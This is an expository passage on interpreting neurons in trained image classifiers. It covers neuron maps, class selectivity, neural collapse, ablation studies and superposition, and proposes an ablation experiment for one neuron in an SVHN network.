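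The weights reflect how the network uses a neuron, and the colours reflect what the neuron responds to. The learning rule tends to make the two agree, although in principle they could differ. During training, a teacher signal makes only the output neuron for the correct digit fire. The rule strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends fire at nearly the same time, and another step rescales the weights so that they compete. A hidden neuron that fires mostly for 3s therefore develops a strong connection to the output neuron for 3s. The layout thus depends on the labels used in training, and its match with the colours mainly confirms that the learning rule worked as intended.

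In the version they mapped, Hao and colleagues trained the hidden layer first, without labels, and its neurons specialized during this training. Each active neuron suppressed the others, and a neuron's firing threshold rose whenever it fired, which kept the same few neurons from dominating the response to every image. Usually no more than ten hidden neurons responded to an image. Different neurons came to represent the same digit even though they competed with each other. A classifier that relied only on the digit assigned to each hidden neuron got about 96% of the test images right.

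### From coloured groups to teamwork

The argument that neurons work together in groups is that the layout places neurons of the same colour near each other without using class labels, so training must have formed these groups.

Some agreement between a neuron's position and its colour is built into the method, because both come from the neuron's activations. Two neurons with nearly identical columns in the activation matrix lie close together and get similar scores for every class, so they usually have the same colour, whatever they respond to. The layout is computed without the labels, although they had some influence on the choice of layout method.

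It is harder to say how well the colours cluster, because nobody measured it. The colouring rule gives each neuron exactly one hue, so even a layer full of polysemantic neurons (neurons that respond to several unrelated things) would divide into colours. What matters is whether the colours occupy separate regions, which an analyst could test with a version of the neighbourhood hit. For each neuron, the analyst would find the six others with the smallest correlation distances and count how many share its hue. With ten equally common hues, random colouring would give about 10%. Taking the distances from the correlation table rather than the map would avoid layout errors, which can be large for hundreds of neurons. Leaving out the palest neurons would also help, since their hues mean little.

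A more fundamental problem with the conclusion about teamwork is that neurons in the same layer of these networks aren't connected to each other. For a given image, each neuron computes its output from the previous layer, independently of the others. The next layer then adds up the outputs of all 512 neurons, whatever their colour.

"Working together" could also mean that each neuron supplies a different part of the information. Such neurons may hardly correlate. For example, a detector for light 3s and one for dark 3s together recognise every 3, but they are slightly farther apart in correlation distance than detectors for two different digits.

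### How selectivity alone produces the groups

Suppose every neuron in a layer is a class specialist. The ten classes are equally common, and each neuron's activation averages 1 for its own class and 0 for the other nine. Each neuron's activation also includes random noise with a variance of 0.01, independent of the image's class and of the noise in other neurons.

A specialist's average is 1 for a tenth of the images and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The noise raises the total variance to 0.10. Two specialists for the same class share the 0.09 but not the noise, so their covariance is 0.09, their correlation is 0.09/0.10 = 0.9, and the distance between them is 0.1.

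Two specialists for different classes never have a high average activation on the same image, so the product of their activations averages 0. Subtracting the product of their means, 0.1 × 0.1, gives a covariance of −0.01, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.1 and a distance of 0.9.

The neuron map of this layer would show ten tight groups, each in one colour, even though no neuron cooperates with any other. Selectivity alone produces the pattern that suggested cooperation. The ten groups are also all equally far apart, which a two-dimensional map cannot show, so some digits would appear side by side for reasons unrelated to the network.

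With $C$ equally common classes, $p = 1/C$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the correlations are

$$r_{\text{same}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p)+\sigma^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{different}} = \frac{-p^2}{p(1-p)+\sigma^2}$$

The table gives the resulting distances for a noise variance of 0.01.

| Number of classes | Distance, same class | Distance, different classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
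| 3 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

With two classes, specialists for opposite classes are as close as specialists for the same class, because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation. A map for a network that tells cats from dogs would mix both colours in one clump, and a reader might conclude that the neurons had not specialised. Using $1-r$ instead of $1-|r|$ would separate the two groups. With 100 classes, specialists for the same class are much farther apart, even though each neuron responds to its own class as strongly as before, because each class is so rare that noise makes up half of a neuron's variance.

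The derivation implies that a layer of nearly perfect specialists should form ten tight clumps on the map, even without colour, but Rauber and colleagues saw only ill-defined clusters on MNIST. Their neurons were probably noisier than the invented ones, or many responded to several digits. With a noise variance of 0.09 instead of 0.01, for example, specialists for the same digit are 0.5 apart. The network still classified nearly every test image correctly, so this accuracy evidently did not require a layer of clean specialists.

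### Neural collapse

The last hidden layer is also where groups by class are easiest to find. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of convolutional network on seven image datasets, including MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They kept training long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. In the last hidden layer, the activations for images of one class moved closer to the class average, and the class averages became equally distant from each other. With the overall mean subtracted, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages approached $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes, or −0.11 for ten, which corresponds to the widest angle that all pairs can have at once.

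The researchers call this neural collapse. Its effect on a neuron map follows from an identity they use, which splits the covariances between neurons into two parts:

$$\Sigma_T = \Sigma_B + \Sigma_W$$

$\Sigma_T$ contains the total covariance for every pair of neurons. $\Sigma_B$ is the part due to differences between class averages, and $\Sigma_W$ is the part due to variation among images of the same class. As collapse progresses, $\Sigma_W$ shrinks to zero. Each neuron then has only ten different outputs, one per class, and the correlation between two neurons depends only on these outputs. A neuron map of a fully collapsed layer therefore shows only how neurons respond to classes.

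The SVHN network had probably begun to collapse. It classified 99.9% of a sample of training images correctly, and Papyan and colleagues treat 99.9% training accuracy as the start of the terminal phase for this dataset. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse is gradual, with signs appearing even before this phase. But collapse was incomplete, at least for the test images used in the map. Light and dark digits still formed separate clusters in the activation projection, whereas full collapse would bring all the 3s to a single point. Label errors may have hindered collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists noise-free labels among the conditions for it, and at least one SVHN training image has a wrong label.

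### Collapse without specialists

Collapse concerns the positions of the classes and does not by itself turn neurons into class specialists. Papyan and colleagues' definition allows any rotation of the whole arrangement of class averages, which changes what each neuron responds to but leaves every distance between images unchanged. The table below shows two invented layers for four classes, both fully collapsed.

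| Class | Layer of specialists (4 neurons) | Layer of shared neurons (3 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

In both layers, any two classes are exactly $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so an activation projection cannot distinguish the layers, but their neuron maps would be very different. In the shared layer, every neuron fires for two classes, no two neurons are correlated, and their colours would be random. A network can therefore separate its classes perfectly without having any class specialists. In a model that treats the last layer's activations as free variables, *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proves that the collapsed arrangements are the only ones with the lowest possible loss. But every rotation of such an arrangement has the same loss, so this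 result gives no reason to expect specialists.

One reason for neurons to specialize by class is that their activations cannot be negative, as in the hidden layers of the networks that Rauber and colleagues trained. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, added this restriction to the simplified model, together with penalties on large weights and large activations. They proved that at the optimum, the average activations for any two classes are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying the two averages neuron by neuron gives products that sum to zero. Since none of these products can be negative, each must be zero. No neuron can then be active for both classes, so every active neuron responds to exactly one class.

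The penalty on activations matters because it is lower for the specialists than for the shared layer in the table. Both layers have no negative activations and keep the classes equally far apart, but the squared activations add up to 4 for the specialists and 6 for the shared layer. Dang and colleagues found that real networks approached the predicted arrangement during training, on datasets that included CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but they set up the training to resemble the model, including a penalty on activations. The training settings that Rauber and colleagues list include no such penalty.

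*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves a similar result without any penalty, by following the network through training. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer, very small starting weights and idealised training in infinitely small steps. After some point in training, each group of neurons fires for every training image of one class and for no other training images.

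In their account, the network's outputs are close to zero while the weights are still tiny, whatever any single neuron does. The direction in which a neuron's weights turn therefore depends almost entirely on its own weights and the images that activate it, and hardly at all on the other neurons. This means dozens of neurons can become specialists for the same class without coordinating.

The proof requires strong assumptions. Any two images of the same class must be positively correlated, and any two images of different classes must be negatively correlated. Min and colleagues report that simple real data come close to meeting this condition. With more than two classes, every neuron must also clearly favour one class from the start, so training sharpens a division that already exists. The theorem does not cover the networks behind the neuron maps, which have several hidden layers and ordinary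 starting weights. It does show that groups of specialist neurons can arise in training without coordination between them.

### What the maps can still reveal

Selectivity explains the groups, but comparing the maps from before and after training is still informative. For two neurons that favour the same class and are otherwise unrelated, the correlation equals the share of their variance that the class explains. If the class explains 5% of it, they are 0.95 apart. The neurons for 8s moved closer together during training, so the digit must explain much more of their activity than it did before. An analyst can also compute this share directly for each neuron, without a map.

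Departures from the ideal pattern are useful too. A neuron that averages 1 for both 3s and 5s, but is otherwise like the invented specialists, is 0.39 from the specialists for either digit. It therefore belongs between the two groups, although the map gives it only one hue. Neurons that lie between groups or differ in colour from their neighbours are good candidates for closer study, once the analyst has ruled out a layout error and a near tie between scores. Two separate groups of the same colour would suggest that the layer distinguishes two kinds of image within a class, such as light and dark digits, which a layer of simple specialists does not do.

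Rauber and colleagues propose that a class with no group could indicate a real weakness. In the model that Dang and colleagues analyse, a class with too few training images has activations of zero at the optimum, so it has no specialists. The output weights for all such classes become identical, and the network cannot tell them apart. However, a missing group does not prove a weakness, since the shared neurons in the table separate all four classes without forming a group for any of them.

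### Controls

To test whether selectivity explains a real map, an analyst could shuffle the activations within each class. For each neuron separately, the analyst would randomly reassign its outputs for the 3s among the 3s, its outputs for the 5s among the 5s, and so on. Each neuron would keep its response to every class, but any other link between neurons would disappear. If the new map looked like the original, then the original would not be evidence of anything beyond selectivity.

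Correlations within a class provide a more sensitive test. The analyst would subtract from each activation the neuron's average for that image's class, then correlate what is left. For the invented specialists, only independent noise remains, so all the correlations fall to zero and the groups vanish. The ordinary map would hardly show even a substantial correlation within a class. If the noise of two specialists for the same digit had a correlation of 0.5, their overall correlation would rise only from 0.90 to 0.95, and the distance between them would fall from 0.10 to 0.05. Even groups that survived the subtraction would not prove that the neurons work together, because neurons can vary together by responding to the same thing, such as thick strokes.

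Shuffling the class labels shows how much colour arises by chance, and also how often neighbours share a hue by chance. Neurons with nearly identical activations would still tend to share a hue after shuffling, so neighbours would probably match more often than the 10% expected from random colouring. The match rate after shuffling is therefore a better baseline for the real map than 10%.

Maps of earlier layers would show whether the groups depend on being next to the output. The perceptrons are convenient for this because their hidden layers are all the same size. The analyst should also draw maps during training, since comparing only the untrained and fully trained network could miss specialists that appeared in an earlier layer and then faded. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) measured how selective the neurons in a ResNet-50, a deep convolutional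 network, were for the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It then fell quickly in the earlier layers over the next three to five epochs, but stayed high in the last layers.

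## Reading the neuron map and the image projection together

A neuron map shows which class each neuron helps most to distinguish, but not which images of that class activate it. An activation projection shows how the images of a class group together, though it doesn't show which neurons tell the groups apart. Rauber and colleagues treat the two as complementary and demonstrate their combined use on neuron 460 in the last hidden layer of the convolutional network for SVHN.

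The activation matrix connects the neuron map to the activation projection. An analyst can pick a neuron on the map and colour each image in the projection by that neuron's activation. The analyst can also start from a cluster of images and score every neuron by how well it separates that cluster from other images.

### From a neuron to its images

On the map, neuron 460 has the hue for the digit 3. To find out what it responds to, Rauber and colleagues coloured the 2,000 points of the activation projection by its activation. Of the two clusters of 3s, neuron 460 was active only for the one with dark digits on light backgrounds. It was also strongly active for an image outside this cluster, a dark 5 on a light background that looks like a 3.

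The colouring shows that the map's label, "3", is too broad, because light 3s don't activate the neuron, and slightly too narrow, because at least one 5 does. "Dark shapes that look like a 3" would be more accurate. The map could not have shown this because its scores compare all the 3s with all the other digits. A neuron that responds to only some 3s can therefore get the same hue as one that responds to all of them.

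The 5 also suggests that neuron 460 may respond to the lower curve that 3s and 5s often share, rather than to the whole digit. One image isn't enough to tell which explanation is better, but an analyst could look at the other dark 5s. The shared curve is the better explanation if most of them activate the neuron, and the whole shape is better if only those that resemble a 3 do.

Overlapping coloured points are hard to count by eye, so two percentages should accompany the picture. Suppose a sample contains 100 dark 3s, and the neuron's activation exceeds some threshold for 90 of them and for 30 other images. The neuron detects 90% of the dark 3s, and 75% of the images that activate it are dark 3s. A neuron that responds to the lower curve of a 3 might also detect 90% of the dark 3s, but its second percentage would be much lower.

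The evidence from the coloured projection is also slightly circular, because neuron 460's activations helped to place the points. If its outputs vary far more than those of other neurons, it could cluster the dark 3s almost by itself, and the colouring would only show that effect. The analyst can check by removing neuron 460's column from the data, recomputing the projection and colouring the new layout by the removed column. If the dark 3s still form a cluster, other neurons distinguish them too.

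### From a group of images to its neurons

The analyst can also work in the opposite direction by selecting a cluster of images, treating it as a temporary class and recolouring the neuron map by how well each neuron separates it from a comparison group. Rauber and colleagues give no example of this, but any method that scores neurons for a class works equally well for a selected group.

The choice of comparison group strongly affects the result. Suppose the sample has 2,000 images, 200 of each digit, and half of each digit's images are dark. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for chance, 1 for perfect separation) for three invented neurons that are either on or off.

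| The neuron is on for | Dark 3s against all other images | Dark 3s against light 3s | Dark 3s against other dark digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Every dark digit | 0.76 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Dark 3s only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron for 3s in general scores almost as high as the specialist for dark 3s in the comparison against all other images. Its score drops to 0.5 in the comparison against light 3s, where the neuron for all dark digits gets the top score. Only the specialist does well in both narrower comparisons, so an analyst looking for neurons like 460 should run both.

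Selecting the images from the projection introduces a bias. t-SNE groups them because their activations are similar, so some neurons are bound to separate them from other images, even if the cluster means nothing. To avoid this, the analyst can describe the cluster in words, find new images that fit the description without looking at their activations, and score the neurons on those.

The neuron map shows how the best neurons relate to each other, whereas a ranked list would only identify them. High-scoring neurons at one spot on the map may all carry the same signal, while those spread over the map probably respond to different properties of the images, such as the upper curve of the 3 and the brightness of the background. The table of correlations can confirm either pattern.

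The map also saves work, since without it an analyst might have to look at 512 coloured activation projections to find an interesting neuron. ActiVis, which Kahng and colleagues built at Facebook, links views in a similar way, including a projection of the examples and a table of activations in which each column is a neuron and each row is either one example or the average of a group. Rauber and colleagues did not test their combined reading with other analysts, so their paper does not show how often people draw correct conclusions from it.

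### Response, information and use

Rauber and colleagues conclude that neuron 460 is "responsible for finding" the cluster of dark 3s. This phrase combines three claims: that the neuron responds to these images, that its activation carries information about whether an image belongs to the cluster, and that the network uses this information to classify images.

A neuron can respond to a group of images without carrying much information about it. In the table above, the neuron for dark digits is on for every dark 3, but 90% of the images that activate it show other digits. The uncertainty about whether an image is a dark 3 is 0.29 bits. Knowing this neuron's state removes only 0.05 bits of that uncertainty, while knowing the specialist's state removes all of it. The coloured projection is evidence that neuron 460 both responds to dark 3s and carries information about them, since dark 3s activate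 it and apparently few other images do.

Neither picture shows whether the network uses the information, because that depends on the weights after this layer. Two networks with the same activations in this layer but different output weights would produce identical pictures, even if neuron 460 had no effect on the output of one of them.

In the last hidden layer, a single neuron's effect is easy to calculate, because each digit's output depends on a weighted sum of the activations. Let $m$ be the margin by which the sum for 3 exceeds the sum for its closest rival, say 5. Switching off neuron 460 changes the margin to

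$$m' = m - (w_{3,460} - w_{5,460})\,a_{460}$$

where $a_{460}$ is the neuron's activation and the two weights connect it to the outputs for 3 and 5. If these weights are equal, the neuron has no effect on the choice between 3 and 5, however informative it is.

Suppose instead that the margin is 6 and neuron 460 contributes 1.2 of it. Without the neuron, the margin is 4.8 and the network still outputs 3. If the other digits have negligible probability, the probability of 3 falls only from 99.8% to 99.2%. But nine other neurons might also contribute 1.2 each, while the rest of the layer contributes −6. Removing any one of the ten doesn't change the output, but removing six lowers the margin to −1.2 and changes the output to 5. An unchanged output after ablating one neuron is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use that neuron.

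### Overall accuracy and the accuracy of one class

Several years ago, researchers began ablating class-selective neurons to test how important they are. The networks they used, like those in the founding study, are small by today's standards. Their results seem to contradict each other, mainly because the researchers measured different things.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) studied a perceptron for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. The researchers calculated the class selectivity index of each unit (a neuron or, in the convolutional networks, a whole filter). They then set each unit's output to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

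In the perceptron, selectivity hardly predicted the damage (rank correlation 0.095), and many highly selective units made little difference. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less. This correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The selectivity index has well-known flaws, but Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information. They concluded that explaining a network by its most selective units may be misleading.

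Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed filters in a similar way but measured accuracy for each class separately. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One filter in the AlexNet for Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy for youth hostels by 23 percentage points and for bedrooms by 15. Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, removing any single filter lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but for more than half of the filters, removal lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points.

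The two studies are compatible. When classes are equally common, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so a loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.06 points. Small gains in other classes can offset that loss. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective filter tends to reduce overall accuracy less, but found that it also tends to reduce accuracy more in the worst-affected class.

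Overall accuracy would be a poor measure for neuron 460 too. If dark 3s make up 5% of the images, misclassifying an additional fifth of them would lower overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

The damage to the worst-affected class is the largest of 365 numbers, so chance inflates it. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the space of a layer's activations, making each new direction a mixture of all the filters. They then removed one direction at a time. This did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a real filter did. The filters are therefore more specialised than arbitrary mixtures of them.

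They also tested whether a filter's selectivity for every class predicts which class loses the most accuracy when the filter is removed. A classifier given these selectivities was trained on filters from three networks and named the correct class for 38.08% of the filters in two others. This is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but the classifier was still wrong for most filters. If neuron maps behave similarly, a neuron's hue suggests which class the network uses it for, but an analyst would have to check.

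### Removing neurons in groups

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter for most classes, others only for particular classes, and some for none. A unit that seems unimportant by itself may just have close substitutes, as in the invented ten-neuron example.

To measure the effect of removing groups of filters, Zhou and colleagues chose a class and repeatedly removed the remaining filter whose removal lowered its accuracy most. On average, removing five filters lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random filters made almost no difference. They appear to have chosen the filters and measured the drop on the same images, which would exaggerate the drop somewhat.

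In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) also removed neurons cumulatively from fully connected networks trained on MNIST, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, averaging their results over 35 to 50 networks per setting. When they ranked the neurons of all layers together, high information or selectivity did not indicate importance. On MNIST, removing the least informative neurons did more harm than removing random ones. But when they ranked each layer separately, the more informative and more selective neurons mattered more, at least in networks that replace negative sums with zero, like those in the founding study.

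Amjad and colleagues explain the reversal as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two neurons in an early layer have selectivities of 0.2 and 0.3, and removing them individually lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points. Two neurons in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them individually lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective neuron lowers accuracy more, but across all four neurons, higher selectivity is associated with a smaller drop in accuracy.

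A neuron map usually covers one layer, so the relevant ranking is the one within layers, and it supports using saturation as a rough guide to importance. The evidence is mixed, however, because Morcos and colleagues found no relationship even within the later layers of their convolutional networks. They removed one filter at a time, which misses redundancy between filters. Their networks also used batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training and made the filters less selective.

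The effect of removing one neuron also depends on dropout. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing any one filter from that layer did much less damage to particular classes, but removing one from the previous layer did more damage. The founding study's convolutional network uses dropout on several earlier layers but not on the last hidden layer. Removing neuron 460 alone may therefore have a larger effect than it would in a layer trained with dropout.

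### Networks trained to avoid class selectivity

Ablation shows what a trained network relies on, but not whether networks need class-selective units in the first place. To study this need, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = L - \alpha S$$

Here $L$ is the usual loss and $S$ is the network's average selectivity index. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it.

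An 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, classified 51.57% of test images correctly without the extra term. With $\alpha = -1$, accuracy rose to 53.60% while average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Even when selectivity fell to 0.12, accuracy was no worse than without the term. In a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20, nearly to zero, and accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy, to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet at $\alpha = 5$.

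The networks might have kept the same selectivity in combinations of units, which the extra term would not measure. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective weighted sums of units. These also became less selective as training discouraged selectivity, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about as selective as before. Class information therefore remained easy to extract near the output, even when single units showed little of it.

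These results are consistent with the damage that Zhou and colleagues observed, because one network may depend on a filter for beds even if another recognises bedrooms equally well without one. For SVHN, the experiments make it likely that a network could classify dark 3s without a neuron like 460, but they provide no evidence about whether the founding study's network relies on its own neuron 460.

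### A neuron map coloured by ablation

In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) combined ablation with a neuron map and an image projection. They trained a network with three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 512 neurons on MNIST, cursive Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. They applied UMAP to the activations for 9,984 test images to draw one map of the images and another of 17,280 neurons from all the hidden layers. They then coloured the neurons by their activation for an example image, by their class selectivity, and by how specifically removing them affected the accuracy of one class.

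The three colourings highlighted different groups. In the clothing network, for example, the neurons most active for a pair of trousers formed different clusters from those most selective for trousers. Meyes and colleagues conclude that no single measure sufficiently describes a neuron's role. It follows that a hue on a neuron map should not be treated as the neuron's function.

However, some of the disagreement may come from the measures themselves. The activations came from a single image, while the selectivity scores used the whole test set. The ablation score has the same form as the selectivity index, with changes in accuracy in place of average activations:

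$$\frac{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\text{rest}}}{\Delta_{\max} + \Delta_{\text{rest}}}$$

A strong colour may reflect a tiny effect, because changes in accuracy can have opposite signs, unlike average activations in these networks. Suppose that removing a neuron lowers accuracy by 1 point for one class and raises it by an average of 0.9 points for the others. With losses counted as positive, the score is 1.9/0.1 = 19. If the removal instead lowers accuracy by 20 points for one class and by an average of 1 point for the others, the score is only 19/21, or 0.90.

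Neuron counts on this map also need careful interpretation. The two fully connected layers contribute 1,024 points, and the other 94% come from convolutional layers, where many neurons share one filter. Meyes and colleagues report that almost three times as many neurons have their most specific effect on trousers as on another class, but these neurons may belong to far fewer independent filters.

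They also removed random halves of single layers. In the network for Japanese characters, removing half of the first layer's filters lowered accuracy by 30.9 points for one class and by only 0.4 for another. The neighbourhood hit hardly changed in the later hidden layers, and a clear effect appeared only at the output. Projections of those hidden layers would therefore have looked about as well separated as before, despite the large loss of accuracy for one class.

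A likely explanation is that the activations for the affected class shifted as a group. The images kept their neighbours, so the class still formed a cluster, but the weights in later layers were adapted to its old position. An activation projection does not give a class a fixed position, so it cannot show this shift. The output margins would show it directly.

### Information that a network does not use

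Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, examined the difference between information and use in text models. They ranked the 768 neurons in a layer of M-BERT, a multilingual language model, by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as number or tense. Two of their rankings relied on probes trained on the activations. For a third, they compared a neuron's average activations for the different values of an attribute:

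$$r_j = \sum_{z,z'} |q_j(z) - q_j(z')|$$

Here $q_j(z)$ is neuron $j$'s average over words with value $z$, such as all plural words.

They then modified the activations of the highest-ranked neurons and measured how the model's predictions changed with respect to the attribute. The neurons from the simple ranking were not the best for a probe, but the model used them more than the neurons the probes selected. The information the neurons encoded overlapped with the information the model used, but the two were not the same.

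This caution applies to discriminative neuron maps, because their colours come from decision trees, which are also classifiers trained on activations. A tree needs only a threshold, so it can use a difference of 0.01 in a neuron's output as easily as a difference of 10. The next layer multiplies the output by a fixed weight, so a tiny difference has little effect unless the weight is very large. This may be one reason a simple difference between averages was better at finding neurons the model used.

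Antverg and Belinkov identify another problem with using the same probe to rank neurons and to test the ranking. In some of their 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, one probe was more accurate with neurons in random order, or even with the worst ones first, than the other probe was with its own best neurons. High accuracy can therefore come from a good classifier rather than a good selection of neurons. An analyst who picks neurons from a map should test them with something other than decision trees, as Rauber did when he tried his selected Madelon features with three classifiers.

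### An experiment for neuron 460

Rauber and colleagues do not report ablating neuron 460, but the experiment would take little computation. It should use all 26,000 test images, which would include about 1,300 dark 3s if digits and contrasts were evenly distributed. The sample of 2,000 contains only about 100, so one changed answer would shift the accuracy on dark 3s by about a percentage point. As before, someone should label the digits as dark or light from the images alone.

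The researchers would then switch off the neuron and record how the margin and accuracy change for each group of images. If the network uses neuron 460 to recognise dark 3s, their margins should fall while those of light 3s hardly change. The dark 5s that resemble 3s should become easier to classify, because the neuron no longer raises the sum for 3. An improvement for these 5s would be especially good evidence, because general damage to the network would be unlikely to cause it.

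Switching a neuron off can mean setting its output to zero or to its average. Morcos and colleagues found that using the average did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks, while Amjad and colleagues saw a few cases in which it did slightly less. The choice probably matters little for neuron 460. If it outputs 2 for dark 3s and 0 for everything else, its average is only 0.1. The choice matters far more for a neuron that outputs zero only for 3s, because setting it to zero gives every image the value that normally indicates a 3.

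The test also needs comparison neurons, including some with the hue for 3 that respond to light 3s, and some with other hues whose average activations and output weights are similar to those of neuron 460. If removing these neurons lowers the margins of dark 3s as much as removing neuron 460 does, neuron 460 has no special role in recognising dark 3s.

Next, the researchers would remove neuron 460 together with the neurons most strongly correlated with it, enlarging the group by one neuron at a time. They should choose these neurons using different images from those used to measure the damage. As a baseline, they would remove random groups of the same size. If removing neuron 460 alone has little effect but removing the correlated group hurts recognition of dark 3s much more than removing random groups does, the network uses the information and stores it redundantly. If removing even the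 whole correlated group has no effect, the network recognises dark 3s in some other way.

Editing the images would test the neuron's description separately from its use. Inverting the brightness of a dark 3 should stop the neuron from activating if it responds only to dark shapes. Erasing the upper half of the digit would show whether the lower curve is enough to activate the neuron.

Finally, the researchers should train several networks from different starting weights. In each one, they should select the neuron that best separates dark 3s from both light 3s and other dark digits, then repeat the ablations. Some networks might classify dark 3s correctly without any single neuron that separates them well.

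## Whether single neurons and given classes are the right units

A discriminative neuron map draws one point per neuron and colours it by one class. This works well if each neuron has a single meaning and the dataset's classes are the meanings worth looking for. Either condition can fail even when the layout and scores are accurate.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this are polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) uses the term only for neurons that respond to many unrelated features. In this literature, a feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout, even if no one has a formula for it.

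A neuron map gives each neuron one hue, so it would present a neuron that responds to both cats and cars as a detector of some kind of cat or some kind of car. A list of the neuron's scores for every class would give more information, but it wouldn't show whether the classes have anything in common. For example, a neuron that separates both 3s and 5s from other digits may respond to a single feature, the lower curve they share, or to two unrelated shapes. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) considers input features that are independent random numbers, in which case a neuron that combines several of them is clearly polysemantic. With photographs, someone has to look at the images and judge whether they share a feature.

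Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, report that some neurons in the networks they had studied match single features well, but that this seems rare in large language models. One explanation they examine is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature then has a direction, which is a list of numbers with one entry per neuron. If feature $i$ is present with strength $x_i$ and has direction $W_i$, the layer's activations are

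$$a = \sum_i x_i W_i$$

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by the feature's direction, neuron by neuron, and adds up the products. This recovers the feature's strength exactly if all the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular. A layer of $n$ neurons can have only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, which means that each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of the others. The disturbance stays small if few features are active at once, and replacing negative values by zero removes part of it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) therefore describes polysemantic networks as compressed versions of larger, hypothetical networks with one neuron per concept.

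Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in tiny networks that squeeze a list of invented features $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then try to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. With five features, two numbers in $h$ and hardly any zeros, the network stored only the two most important features. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the step that removes negative values stored only as many features as there were numbers in $h$.

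According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), conditions favour superposition when there are far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that rare features are therefore natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to the mapped networks. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalizes from their toy models to real networks. The layer that Rauber and colleagues mapped has 512 neurons for ten classes, so it has enough neurons to represent the classes. It could run short of neurons only if it also represents many other properties, such as stroke width, slant and borders. Polysemantic neurons can also appear without a shortage, because rotating the activations of a layer in which each neuron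 responds to one class gives neurons that respond to mixtures of classes.

However, the function that replaces negative sums with zero acts on each neuron separately. This makes the neurons' own axes different from other directions, so training somewhat favours aligning features with them. Zhou and colleagues found that real filters are more specialised than random mixtures of filters, which fits this account. Whether a given layer has mostly clean or mostly mixed neurons therefore has to be measured.

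### Three classes on two neurons

The map fails even in the smallest case of more classes than neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations depend only on which of three equally common classes an image belongs to.

| Class | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.87 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.13 |

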